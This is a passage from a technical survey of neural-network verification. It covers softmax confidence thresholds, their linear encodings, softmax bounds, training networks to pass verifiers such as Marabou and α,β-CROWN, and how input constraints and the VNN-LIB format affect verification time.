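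Dividing the budget unequally is one such finer test. In the example, B could receive 0.87 and C 0.05, for a total of 0.92, which is within the budget of 0.923. The margin must then be at least 0.14 over B and at least 3.00 over C. Both conditions hold everywhere in the set, so the claim is proved. Any division is valid if the shares total no more than the budget, and a user can choose one from rough bounds on the margins.

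### A language for confidence conditions

*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) defines a small grammar for combining a score threshold with other conditions. The grammar's basic statements are linear inequalities on the logits and comparisons between a class's softmax score, called *confidence* in the paper, and a number. Users can join these statements with "and" and "or". ACR needs only one statement, that the confidence of the correct class is at least η.

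Two results convert the confidence statements into linear ones. The *lead* of a class is its logit minus the largest of the other logits.

- To guarantee that the confidence is above b, it is enough that the lead is above ln((n − 1)b/(1 − b)). This is the sufficient condition derived above. If it fails with lead δ or less, where δ is the required value, the true confidence is at most 1/(1 + e^(−δ)), which gives the 0.907 for ten classes and b = 0.52.
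- To guarantee that the confidence is below b, it is enough that the lead is below ln(b/(1 − b)), because the strongest rival alone then keeps the score down. If this fails, the true confidence is at least 1/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − b)/b). For ten classes and b = 0.8, an input that the linear test counts as 80% confident may really have a confidence of only 31%.

Once the threshold is fixed, the older bounds from Athavale and colleagues give the same two conditions on the lead as this approximation. Afzal and colleagues present it as different because its formula includes the user's threshold.

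The translation remains sound when users combine statements. The grammar does not allow "not" before a confidence statement, so replacing each statement with a stronger one can only make the whole postcondition stronger. If the network satisfies the linear version, it also satisfies the original.

### Turning a compound condition into one output

The competition's file format allows any combination of linear conditions, but Afzal and colleagues point out that most leading verifiers work best when the condition contains only "and" or only "or". Rewriting a nested condition as a single list of alternatives can make it exponentially larger. Instead of changing the verifier, they add layers to the network that compute whether the condition holds.

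Conditions joined only by "and" are easy to encode. To check that several linear expressions are all at most 0, the extra layer applies a ReLU to each expression and adds the results. The sum is 0 if every expression is at most 0 and positive otherwise. For the two-class network and η = 0.6, the added output is ReLU(0.405 − margin). It equals 0.205 at the corner, so the threshold is violated there. For η = 0.52, the added output is ReLU(0.080 − margin), which is 0 throughout the set.

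Nesting "and" inside "or" creates a conflict because zero means true in the "and" layer but false in the "or" layer, which checks whether at least one expression is positive. The construction therefore replaces a signal v with b − v before passing it on, with b chosen to suit the next layer. It also needs a small tolerance, written γ here to distinguish it from the score threshold. An "and" layer's output means true if it is at most γ, and an "or" layer's output means true if it is at least γ.

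Suppose a counterexample is any output for which p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0, or else r ≤ 0, where p, q and r are linear expressions in the logits. The rules of Afzal and colleagues give

a = ReLU(γ/2 + p) + ReLU(γ/2 + q)

output = ReLU(2γ − a) + ReLU(γ − r)

and the output is at least γ whenever the description fits. If p and q are both at most 0, each term of a is at most γ/2, so a is at most γ and the first term of the output is at least γ. If r is at most 0, the second term is at least γ.

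The reverse can fail by a small amount. With γ = 0.2, p = −1, q = 0.05 and r = 1, we get a = 0.15 and an output of 0.25, which is above γ even though q and r are both positive. For conditions written as an "or" of "and"s or an "and" of "or"s, Afzal and colleagues show that an input flagged this way misses the condition's inequalities by at most 2γ. They recommend the smallest γ that the solver's numerical precision can support, and use 0.0001 in their experiments.

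Their soundness theorem combines the two steps. The added layers detect every output that fits the description of a counterexample, so if the verifier proves that the new output stays below γ on the whole input set, the linear postcondition holds, and so does the original condition on confidence. For reported violations, the softmax step introduces far more error than the layers do. The layers can shift a logit condition by 0.0002, while the softmax step for ten classes leaves a gap of 2.20 between the sufficient and the necessary margin.

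ACR alone doesn't need this machinery. A counterexample to the sufficient condition is an input where the margin over at least one class is too small. This is a plain "or" over the classes, which leading verifiers already support.

### How well does it work in practice?

Afzal and colleagues report 8,870 benchmarks. Their appendix lists only 458 combinations of a network and a standard robustness property: 90 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 305 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), 45 for German traffic signs and 18 for ImageNet. They presumably reached the larger total by counting each variant of robustness and each threshold separately. The networks range from 512 ReLUs to more than 13 million.

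Marabou ran in two ways, with the condition written directly in its own interface and with the added layers. α,β-CROWN has no interface for such conditions, so it could run only with the layers. α,β-CROWN did best. Afzal (2026) calls this unsurprising in his doctoral thesis, *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, because α,β-CROWN combines several fast methods, including attacks that search for counterexamples. Marabou did better with the layers than without them, which is better evidence for the encoding because the solver is the same in both runs. The comparison covers only the MNIST networks, the largest of which has 1,536 ReLUs, because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the bigger networks.

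The variant closest to ACR is Afzal and colleagues' *strong robustness*, which sets two confidence thresholds. If the network's confidence on the unperturbed image is at least the higher threshold, then every image in the ε-ball must keep the same class with confidence above the lower one. Images that start below the higher threshold pass automatically and are labelled "trivial safe". The property that Casadio and colleagues renamed strong classification robustness has no such exemption, and it refers to the correct class rather than the class the network predicts.

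For MNIST, the lower thresholds were 15%, 17% and 20%. Thresholds this low make sense here because the property separately requires the class to stay the same. The linear version enforces that requirement automatically, because with ten classes the three thresholds translate into leads of 0.46, 0.61 and 0.81, and a class with a positive lead is the winner. The first version of *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025) uses this fact to check the class and the confidence with a single test.

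Beyond the 15% threshold, α,β-CROWN had no timeouts on the MNIST networks, and the first version describes its timeouts as almost zero overall. Marabou's timeout rates appear only as points on a chart. There were also no non-trivial proofs beyond 15%, which makes α,β-CROWN's lack of timeouts less impressive. Every case was either unsafe or exempt, and a verifier can often find a counterexample much faster than it can prove that none exists.

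Afzal and colleagues conclude that these networks are not strongly robust at the given thresholds, but the softmax approximation makes that conclusion less certain. The higher threshold for MNIST was only 22%, because the networks had low confidence even on unperturbed images. Suppose an image has a confidence of 22%. At the 20% threshold, the required lead of 0.81 means that no other class may have a score above 22%/2.25, or 9.8%. But the nine other classes share 78%, an average of 8.7% each, so one class slightly above that average can make the *unperturbed* image fail the linear test, even though its confidence is above 20%. Afzal and colleagues mention that no erroneous counterexamples turned up, but they do so when discussing the error from the added layers. Running each counterexample through softmax would show how many of the unsafe verdicts are real.

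On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the higher threshold was 57.5%, which was the average confidence on unperturbed images. The lower thresholds were 30%, 35% and 40%. Raising the lower threshold on CIFAR-10 produced more violations and fewer proofs, as expected, and hardly changed the number of timeouts. The traffic-sign networks gave every unperturbed image a confidence of 100%, so none of those images was exempt.

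Conditions that mix "and" with "or" take much longer to verify. One variant, *top-k-relaxed robustness*, accepts an input if either the winning class or the set of the two highest classes is the same as for the unperturbed image. Every network that satisfies the standard property at an image also satisfies this one, so at least as many claims are true. But on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN proved only 51% of them, down from 72% for the standard property, and timeouts rose from 13% to 39%. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the more complex condition is responsible.

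### Tighter bounds on softmax

The equal division of the budget uses only the smallest margin. A verifier with a lower bound on each margin can do better by inserting them all into the exact formula for the score. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the result a constant bound because it is one number for the whole input set. If the margin bounds are exact, the constant bound proves every claim that the equal division proves. For the three-class version of the small network, the constant bound is 0.538, which is the true minimum.

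The constant bound can be loose because it combines the worst margins even if they occur at different inputs. Suppose that, as a quantity t goes from 0 to 1 across an input set, the margin over B rises linearly from 0.5 to 2 while the margin over C falls linearly from 2 to 0.5. No input has both margins equal to 0.5, but the constant bound is computed as if one did.

Wei and colleagues avoid this with bounds that vary with the logits. Their *exponential-reciprocal* (ER) lower bound replaces each exponential by the straight line, or chord, between its values at the two ends of its range. An exponential curves upwards, so the chord lies above it. Adding the chords therefore overestimates the sum, and the reciprocal underestimates the score. An earlier *linear* bound also replaces the reciprocal by a straight line, which loses more. In the example with t, the methods give these results:

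| Method | Guaranteed score | ACR at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division or constant bound | 0.452 | not proved |
| Linear bound | 0.566 | proved |
| ER bound | 0.574 | proved |
| True minimum | 0.574 | holds |

The ER bound is exact here because the two chords always add up to the same number.

This bound is also convenient for checking a fixed threshold η. The reciprocal is at least η exactly when the sum inside it is at most 1/η, and with chords that sum is linear in the logits. The test is therefore a single linear inequality, which an ordinary verifier can accept once it has a valid range for each difference between logits. Splitting the input set narrows those ranges, which brings the chords closer to the exponentials.

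Wei and colleagues derive a third family of bounds, called *log-sum-exp* (LSE), from the logarithm of the sum. They prove that the ER bounds are always at least as tight as the linear ones, and that the LSE upper bound is always at least as tight as the ER upper bound. For lower bounds, which are the ones used to prove ACR, they show that LSE is tighter than ER when there are two classes. The two-class case matters least for a score threshold, because a single margin already gives the exact answer.

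With more classes, neither lower bound is always tighter. Wei and colleagues tested two LSE versions on artificial data. One was tighter when the largest score averaged below about 0.8, and the other when it averaged above about 0.9. But when the class being checked clearly has the largest score, the second version is identical to the ER bound. The simpler ER bound is therefore usually enough for ACR on a confident network, while LSE is worth trying on a less confident one.

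Wei and colleagues' experiments with groups of five networks come close to checking ACR, since they bound the worst value of −ln(score of the correct class) in each ε-ball. On 100 MNIST images with ε = 4/256, the average bound was 0.726 with the linear method, 0.697 with the ER lower bound and 0.690 with LSE. The LSE figure corresponds to a typical guaranteed score of about 0.50, compared with 0.90 without perturbation. On CIFAR-10, ER was slightly better than LSE. The nonlinear bounds improved modestly on the linear method but took about 92 seconds per MNIST image instead of 11. They caution that they used a general-purpose solver, so the times show only that the problems can be solved.

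Softmax bounds matter more when softmax is inside a network, as in the attention layers of transformers, because errors there spread through later layers. On a medium-sized attention network for MNIST with ε = 5/256, Wei and colleagues certified 30% of 500 images with the linear bound and 72% with straight-line versions of one of the LSE bounds.

Neither group compares its method directly with the other's. The chord and constant bounds lose less precision in the softmax step than the margin test does whenever there are more than two classes and the ranges of the margins are accurate. But Wei and colleagues also approximate the rest of the network, replacing each unstable ReLU with a region that includes impossible values. This can make the ranges loose enough to cancel the advantage. The margin test of Afzal and colleagues needs no ranges in advance, so a complete verifier can decide it exactly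 and may prove a claim that the tighter softmax bound does not.

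## Do networks trained for the score threshold pass verification?

If a network is trained only for accuracy, its score usually falls below the threshold somewhere in the ε-ball. A verifier can detect this but not fix it, so several groups have included the threshold in training. In the first of these experiments to include proofs, this made almost no difference. A 2026 experiment reached proof rates above 90%, but its threshold was on a logit, and meeting that threshold does not guarantee that the network classifies correctly.

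### From a threshold to a penalty

Classifiers normally learn by minimising *cross-entropy*, which for a single example is −ln(score of the correct class). Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2021), in *Property-driven Training*, the first version of their robustness paper, add a penalty for violating the property:

total loss = α · cross-entropy + β · penalty

The penalty for approximate classification robustness (ACR) comes from DL2. It is the amount by which the correct class's score falls below η, or max(η − score of the correct class, 0). Here η is 0.52, α is 1 and β is 0.2.

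Ideally, training would compute the penalty at the worst input in the ε-ball, but a complete search takes too much computation to repeat at every step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is a faster substitute. It repeatedly moves the input a short distance in a direction that makes the output worse, and pulls back any coordinate that leaves the ball.

Take the small network at (0.05, 0.5), with ε = 0.2, no limit to [0, 1] and steps of 0.1. Lowering either coordinate lowers the score for A, so the first step leads to (−0.05, 0.4), where the score is 0.475. The second leads to the corner (−0.15, 0.3), where h1 is 0, h2 is 0.1 and the logit of A is −0.8. The score there is 0.31, so

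penalty = 0.52 − 0.31 = 0.21

The cross-entropy at the original input is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29, and the total loss is 0.29 + 0.2 · 0.21, or about 0.33.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this total. At the corner h1 outputs zero, so a small change to its weight of 10 has no effect on the penalty. Raising the constant in the logit of A from −1 to −0.12 would raise the score there to 0.52. But it would also raise the score for A everywhere else, changing the network's answer at (−0.25, 0.5) from B to A. If B is the correct class there, cross-entropy pushes the constant back down. The weights α and β determine whether the penalty or the cross-entropy has more influence on the constant.

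Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training* describes how to generate such losses automatically from the specification the verifier will check. The translation is easy to get wrong. The tutorial's introductory example turns "the output is greater than 2" into the loss "output minus 2", but minimising that loss pushes the output below 2.

### Three measures of success

Casadio and colleagues distinguish three ways to measure how well a network meets a property on a dataset:

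- *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of data points for which the property holds at every input in the ε-ball. Establishing it takes a verifier.
- *Constraint security* is the share of data points for which an attack such as PGD fails to find a violation.
- *Constraint accuracy* is the share of randomly chosen inputs in the balls that comply, averaged over the data points.

If the property holds throughout a ball, neither attacks nor random sampling can find a violation there, so satisfaction cannot exceed the other two measures. Fischer and colleagues use "constraint accuracy" for what is called security here.

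The small network gives a score of at least 0.52 to about 75% of the inputs in the ball around (0.05, 0.5). PGD finds a violation at its first step, so this data point counts as zero for both security and satisfaction. A few random samples would probably find a violation too, since the inputs have only two coordinates.

Networks trained for the score threshold would probably fail verification if their inputs have hundreds of pixels. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of equal size. An attacker can shift every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, so that all 784 effects add up. In a random perturbation, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the margin (one standard deviation) is about 1/48 of the change the attacker can cause. A network can therefore satisfy the requirement on practically every random sample and still fail under an attack that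 uses a small fraction of ε.

The measured rates show the same gap. Casadio and colleagues found a constraint accuracy above 98% for ACR, but their preliminary runs with the verifier Marabou confirmed that high constraint satisfaction is very hard to achieve. In their 2025 framework for property-driven training, Flinkow and colleagues tested an ordinary MNIST network for standard robustness, which limits how much the outputs may change. The network stayed within this limit on 85.6% of random samples but only 0.5% of the inputs that PGD found.

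### Proof rates in the 2022 experiment

The 2022 version of the paper by Casadio and colleagues added a larger set of proofs. They trained networks with 30 hidden neurons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and on German traffic signs. They then used Marabou to try to prove classification robustness (CR) with ε = 0.1 around 200 test images from each dataset.

| Training | CR proved, Fashion-MNIST | CR proved, traffic signs |
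|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5% (3 images) | 0.5% (1 image) |
| With the threshold penalty | 2.0% (4 images) | 1.0% (2 images) |
| With a Lipschitz penalty | 34.0% (68 images) | 4.5% (9 images) |

Threshold training gained one image on each dataset, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The Lipschitz penalty, which applies when the outputs change by more than a fixed multiple of the perturbation, did much better on Fashion-MNIST. A likely reason is that it keeps reducing the network's sensitivity even where the correct class already has a high output, whereas the threshold penalty stops once that output reaches 0.52.

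The result is weak evidence against training for a score threshold, because these networks had clamped outputs instead of softmax scores. With clamped outputs, a network could meet the training condition perfectly and still not satisfy CR.

The table also has no results for the threshold property, so it can't show whether the networks trained with the penalty learned to meet the threshold. Marabou could have checked this, because without softmax the condition that one output be at least 0.52 is a single linear inequality, which is simpler than comparing that output with nine others.

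### Proofs of the threshold property

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) report the missing measurement in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. They trained small convolutional networks from five random starting points, then ran Marabou on a random subset of the test images with a limit of 30 seconds per query. The property required the logit of the correct class to be at least 0.7 for MNIST, with ε = 0.1, and at least 0.6 for Fashion-MNIST. For Fashion-MNIST, the paper gives ε as 0.2 in its list of settings but as 0.1 beside the results.

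They compared DL2's penalty, which has a floor at zero, with a loss that has no floor and equals the threshold minus the logit. All figures below are averages over the five runs. The attack column shows the share of images on which an attack using the loss without the floor found no violation.

| Dataset and training | Random samples that comply | No violation found by attack | Proved | Undecided |
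|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy only | 99.9% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 14.2% |
| MNIST, DL2 penalty | 100.0% | 62.7% | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| MNIST, loss without floor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy only | 99.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DL2 penalty | 100.0% | 39.4% | 15.2% | 17.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, loss without floor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

For networks trained with the new loss, Marabou found no counterexample on either dataset and timed out on every image it didn't verify. The networks' ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. These results indicate that loss-based training can produce networks that pass verification, at least for networks this small.

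The improvement comes from removing the floor rather than from the new loss's logic, which Flinkow and colleagues designed to have smooth versions of "and" and "or". The threshold property contains neither, and a loss based on an older logic, signal temporal logic, gave identical figures because it also uses the plain difference.

They suggest this happens because DL2's gradient vanishes too early. In the small network, the score at (0.05, 0.5) is 0.75. The penalty max(0.52 − 0.75, 0) is zero there and stays zero after any tiny change to the input, so an attack that maximises the penalty has no gradient to follow. The plain difference, 0.52 − 0.75 = −0.23, has a gradient that points towards the corner containing the violation.

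The attack results support this explanation. On the MNIST networks trained with DL2, an attack using DL2's own penalty found no violations, while an attack using the new loss found them on 37% of the images. DL2 as first published may be stronger than these results suggest, because Fischer and colleagues have the attack minimise the loss of the *negated* condition, here max(score − 0.52, 0), which does have a gradient until the attack finds a violation.

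### High logits without correct answers

A logit of at least 0.7 doesn't stop the network from changing its answer, as Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge. Training could satisfy the property by raising all the logits together, because cross-entropy, like the softmax scores, stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount. The results don't show whether this happened, because Flinkow and colleagues don't report how many of the same networks also satisfy CR. The 93.4% and 99.0% figures show that training can make a logit threshold provable, but they don't establish ACR, which needs a threshold on the softmax score.

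In a separate experiment, networks were trained directly for CR, which was then verified with ε = 0.2. On MNIST, the new loss reached 46.0% verified CR, compared with 10.4% for DL2 and 0% for ordinary training, but reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 23.2%, while the other two methods reached 0%. The new loss's MNIST result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

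The loss in this experiment is closely related to ACR. Writing z_i for the logit of class i and c for the correct class, their formula for CR reduces to

loss = (1/p) · ln(sum over all i of e^(p·(z_i − z_c)))

where p controls how strongly the largest rival dominates. When p is 1, this is exactly −ln(score of the correct class), the cross-entropy. Keeping it at or below −ln 0.52, about 0.654, throughout the ball is the same as satisfying ACR at 0.52. The reported networks used p = 5, which amounts to multiplying the logits by 5, taking the cross-entropy and dividing by 5.

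Minimising cross-entropy at inputs found by an attack is called *adversarial training*, a standard method for making networks robust. The new loss for CR is therefore a rescaled version of an existing one. The 2026 comparison includes no network trained with the unscaled loss, so it doesn't show how much the rescaling helps. Neither Flinkow and colleagues nor Casadio and colleagues measured how often a verifier could prove a softmax threshold for such a network.

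### How stable are the high rates?

An earlier result from the same line of work looked even better. In the 2025 poster *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained networks to recognise the visible faces of a die without ever predicting two opposite faces together. With ε = 16/255, Marabou proved this property for all 66 images after training with a smooth loss, but for none of 49 after training with DL2, even though every random sample had satisfied it.

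The 2026 paper tested the same condition over five runs with a revised loss and a much smaller ε of 4/255. The best setting reached 82.9%, but the rate fell to 14.7% when Flinkow and colleagues also required the network to predict one face from each opposite pair. A perfect score from one small test is therefore weak evidence that the method works reliably, especially for more demanding properties.

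### Training on the verifier's bounds

All of these methods use an attack to find bad inputs during training. If the attack misses the worst input, the penalty is too small, and even a penalty of zero doesn't prove that the property holds. *Certified training* replaces the attack with the verifier's bounds. For ACR, the penalty becomes η minus a guaranteed lower bound on the score, with a floor at zero. This penalty is always at least as large as the true shortfall, so when it reaches zero, the bound proves ACR for that training input.

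For the small network on the full ball, h1 is at least 0 and h2 is at least 0.1, so the logit of A is at least −0.8 and the score is at least 0.31. This bound is exact, and the penalty is again 0.21. Looser bounds would raise the penalty, which would also push training towards networks that are easier to bound.

In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues suggested certified training as a possible way to overcome the weak guarantees of attack-based losses. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, α,β-CROWN can supply bounds with usable gradients for this purpose. In a quadrotor control task, certified training produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

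## Why does restricting the inputs shorten the verifier's search?

Restricting a network's inputs narrows the range of values its neurons can take. Fewer ReLUs are then unstable and the bounds on the output are tighter, so the verifier has fewer cases to examine. Training can also make a network easier to verify, but unlike restricting the inputs, it changes the network.

### One range, step by step

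The small network with input (0.05, 0.5) and ε = 0.2 illustrates each of these steps. The table compares the full ε-ball with the part where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. In both columns, x2 runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

| | Full ball | Ball with inputs in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x1 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Range of x1 + 0.1, the input of h1 | −0.05 to 0.35 | 0.1 to 0.35 |
| State of h1 | unstable | stable |
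| Lower bounds on h1 and h2 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Lower bound on the margin | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sign combinations to consider | 2 | 1 |

With the range, both ReLUs copy their inputs, so the margin is a linear function:

10·(x1 + 0.1) + 2·(x2 − 0.2) − 1 = 10·x1 + 2·x2 − 0.4

Within the range, the margin's lowest value is 0.2, at (0, 0.3), so this one calculation proves classification robustness (CR). Without the range, the lower bound is −0.8, which neither proves nor disproves CR. The input (−0.15, 0.3) has a margin of exactly −0.8, so CR is false on the full ball.

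An unstable ReLU also makes the verifier's bounds less precise. Most verifiers replace its bent graph with two straight lines, one above and one below. If the ReLU's input runs from −l to u, with l and u positive, the usual pair of parallel lines is l·u/(l + u) apart. For h1 on the full ball, that gap is 0.05 · 0.35 / 0.4, or about 0.044, and the logit of A multiplies it by 10. On the restricted set, the graph is straight, so there is no gap. In a deep network, each gap widens the ranges in the next layer, which can make more neurons unstable there.

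In this example, the range affected whether the claim was true as well as how much work the verifier had to do. In the toy network of Bunel and colleagues, it affects only the work. For inputs between −2 and 2, the network's output, −ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(−u − v), always exceeds −5, but a bound that uses only the range of each ReLU is −8, too low to prove this. If the inputs lie between 0 and 2, both ReLUs are stable and the output is −(u + v), which is at least −4. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, both ReLUs are still unstable, but each reaches at most 2, so the same simple method gives a bound of −4 and proves the claim. Narrower ranges can therefore reduce the verifier's work even when they don't make any ReLU stable.

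### The same claim with and without narrow ranges

To measure how restricting the inputs affects verification time, an experiment has to keep the claim fixed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) did this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, using a verifier that was among the fastest of its time. It solves a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Only unstable ReLUs need such a variable, which is 0 for "off" and 1 for "on".

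The verifier normally computes the neuron ranges from the ε-ball around the image. The comparison version computed them from the set of all valid images, with every pixel between 0 and 1, and restricted the inputs to the ball only when the main search began. Both versions checked the same property over the same inputs. The network was an MNIST classifier trained for robustness, with ε = 0.1, and the times are averages per image.

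| Neuron ranges computed from | Time for ranges | Time for search | Total | Mean search nodes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ε-ball | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| All valid images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |

Ignoring the ball when computing the initial ranges made the verifier about 16 times slower overall and the search about 700 times slower. With ranges computed from the ball, the median number of search nodes was zero, so at least half of the images needed no search. The slower version's times exclude about an hour spent once on computing ranges that it could reuse for every image. Verifiers now routinely compute their ranges from the ball, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

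The small network loses precision in the same way. If x2 can be anywhere in [0, 1], the input of h2 ranges from −0.2 to 0.8, so h2 is unstable and the lower bound on the margin falls from 0.2 to 0, just too low for a proof. Because this network has only one layer of ReLUs, a verifier recovers the lost 0.2 as soon as it adds the ball back. In a deeper network, the loose ranges have already spread through the later layers before the verifier adds the ball.

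Tjeng and colleagues also found that the number of unstable ReLUs predicted verification time better than the size of the network. Two of their networks had the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. One had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. The unstable ReLUs may not explain all of the difference in time, because the verifier could also rule out six or seven of the nine wrong digits from the bounds alone in the fastest of these three networks, and none in the slowest.

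The 2026 verification competition had a benchmark that changes stability directly. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, a program called Relusplitter takes a network and rewrites it so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The property stays the same and becomes harder to verify, and the rewritten instances had three times the usual time limit. The small network shows how such a rewriting is possible. Wherever x2 is at least 0.2,

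h2 = 0.3 + ReLU(x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x2)

On the ball, x2 runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so both of the new ReLUs are unstable, whereas h2 was stable.

### Larger balls

Increasing ε has the opposite effect to restricting the inputs. In Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training* tutorial, a verifier proved 413 of 500 Fashion-MNIST images robust at the smallest of four ε values, then 149, 19 and 0 as ε increased. The count falls both because a larger ball is harder to verify and because it is more likely to contain a real counterexample. The tutorial doesn't report how many of the unproved images had a counterexample.

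Both causes are visible in the small network. On the full ball, the lowest margin is 1.1 − 12ε for ε up to 0.15, so CR fails once ε reaches about 0.092. The neuron h1 becomes unstable only when ε exceeds 0.15. Between these two values, CR is false but still easy to decide, because the network is linear on the whole ball and the worst corner is a counterexample. If both inputs must stay in [0, 1], x1 cannot fall below 0 and CR holds for every ε below 0.3.

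### Where the user writes the range

Vehicle doesn't assume that pixels lie between 0 and 1. Its type for images fixes only the number and arrangement of the pixels, so the user has to state the range. The tutorial does this with a condition called `validImage`. For a network with a plain list of inputs, such as the small one, the equivalent would be:

```
validInput x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1
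```

Here `x ! i` is the i-th input. The robustness property then has this form:

```
boundedByEpsilon perturbation and validInput perturbed => advises perturbed label
```

The precondition is to the left of the arrow. The postcondition, to the right, is that the network gives the perturbed input the right label. If the user deletes `and validInput perturbed`, the claim covers the full ball. Vehicle would accept any other condition in its place, including one that excludes inputs the network will receive in use.

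Limiting pixels to the range from 0 to 1 adds no complexity to the verifier's calculations, because the set of allowed inputs is still a box. For a pixel with brightness p, the ball allows values from p − ε to p + ε, and the range cuts this to the interval from max(0, p − ε) to min(1, p + ε). This can make the box much smaller for handwritten digits, where most pixels are background with value 0, because the range halves the interval for each of them.

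### Which constraints can a verifier read?

Most verifiers read their queries in a format called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give its current version a formal grammar. A query declares one or more networks and then lists conditions, called assertions, on their inputs and outputs. An assertion can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". It can also refer to a neuron inside the network. The following constraints on the small network all fit the grammar:

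| Kind of constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Range for each input (a box) | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 |
| Linear inequality | x1 + x2 ≥ 0.4 |
| Choice between separate sets | x1 = 0 or x1 = 1 |
| Euclidean ball | (x1 − 0.05)² + (x2 − 0.5)² ≤ 0.04 |
| Condition on a hidden neuron | h1 ≥ 0.05 |

The grammar has no exponentials, so a user cannot write a softmax formula directly as an assertion. It also doesn't separate preconditions from postconditions. A solver looks for inputs that satisfy every assertion at once. An input constraint is another assertion, so adding one can remove counterexamples but never create them.

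Roy and colleagues say that version 1.0 had the same comparisons and arithmetic, but Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints. They probably disagree because version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so each tool accepted its own variant and users could rely only on the simplest forms.

A tool that can read a constraint may still be unable to solve the problem. Most benchmarks in the 2026 competition use boxes, which are small ranges around each pixel, ranges for each number that encodes a sentence, or ranges for a machine's position and speed. The rules also allow an "or" in the precondition, so a property can cover several boxes. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions of the format, and tools fell back on version 1.0 when they could not recognize something. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. VNN-LIB's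 solver database lists each verifier's self-reported capabilities to help users find a suitable tool.

Support for distances other than the maximum norm depends on the method. Vehicle's language can express Euclidean distance, but according to its tutorial, Marabou works with linear arithmetic and may not be able to check such a property. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues accepts any set made of finitely many pieces with flat faces. It can also find the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, measured by the maximum norm, the Euclidean norm or the sum of the absolute changes.

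If a tool accepts only boxes as preconditions, the user can still impose other constraints by adding connections that copy the inputs to the output layer, then writing the constraints as conditions on the outputs. One of the competition's benchmarks, which compares an aircraft-taxiing controller with a linear approximation, used this method because of the limits of the older format. The logical meaning is the same, since a counterexample must satisfy every condition, but the search time may differ. If the tool uses output conditions only at the end, the constraint doesn't narrow the neuron ranges, just as the ball didn't in the slower version of Tjeng and colleagues' experiment.

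### Smaller sets that are harder to search

Inputs in a box vary independently, so the verifier can find the lowest value of a weighted sum simply by setting each input to whichever of its two limits gives the lower result. It does this for every neuron, often in thousands of cases at once. If a constraint links several inputs, they no longer vary independently, and the verifier has to solve an optimisation problem to find the lowest value.

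Suppose the two inputs of the small network can change only in opposite directions, so that x1 + x2 stays within 0.02 of 0.55. This constraint leaves a thin diagonal strip covering just under 10% of the full ball. But x1 can still take any value from −0.15 to 0.25, and x2 any value from 0.3 to 0.7, so a verifier that tracks only separate ranges still gets a lower bound of −0.8 on the margin. The true minimum on the strip is −0.14. To get a bound closer to this minimum, the verifier must carry the linear constraint through its calculations or split the ball into smaller boxes and drop those that miss the strip.

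The lowest value of a weighted sum over a Euclidean ball is easy to compute, despite the ball's curved boundary. It is the value at the centre minus ε times the length of the weight vector. For weights of 10 and 2 and ε = 0.2, the sum can fall by at most 2.04, compared with 2.4 over the box. But if a user also requires each input to lie in [0, 1], the set may no longer be a complete ball, and this formula can overestimate the fall. With the maximum norm, the set is still a box after the same requirement is added, though it may be smaller.

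Input sets made up of separate points can be much harder to search. Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into verification queries. Solving a puzzle means assigning "true" or "false" to up to 100 variables so that every clause in a list has at least one true part. A clause might be "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The network's inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. An extra output is positive when any input is strictly between 0 and 1, and the query excludes inputs that make it positive.

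Without the restriction that every input be 0 or 1, the problem would be trivial. In the usual encoding, the three parts of a clause must add up to at least 1, and setting every input to 0.5 gives each clause a total of 1.5. With the restriction, only the corners of the box remain. They have no volume, but 100 variables give 2^100 corners, and no known algorithm searches them efficiently in every case.

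Verifiers can also use more flexible shapes than boxes to describe the values inside the network. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) lists several that enclose the outputs more tightly but take too much computation for large networks. Whether a constraint saves time therefore depends on how much it tightens the bounds and how much computation the verifier needs to use it.

### Constraints the solver derives

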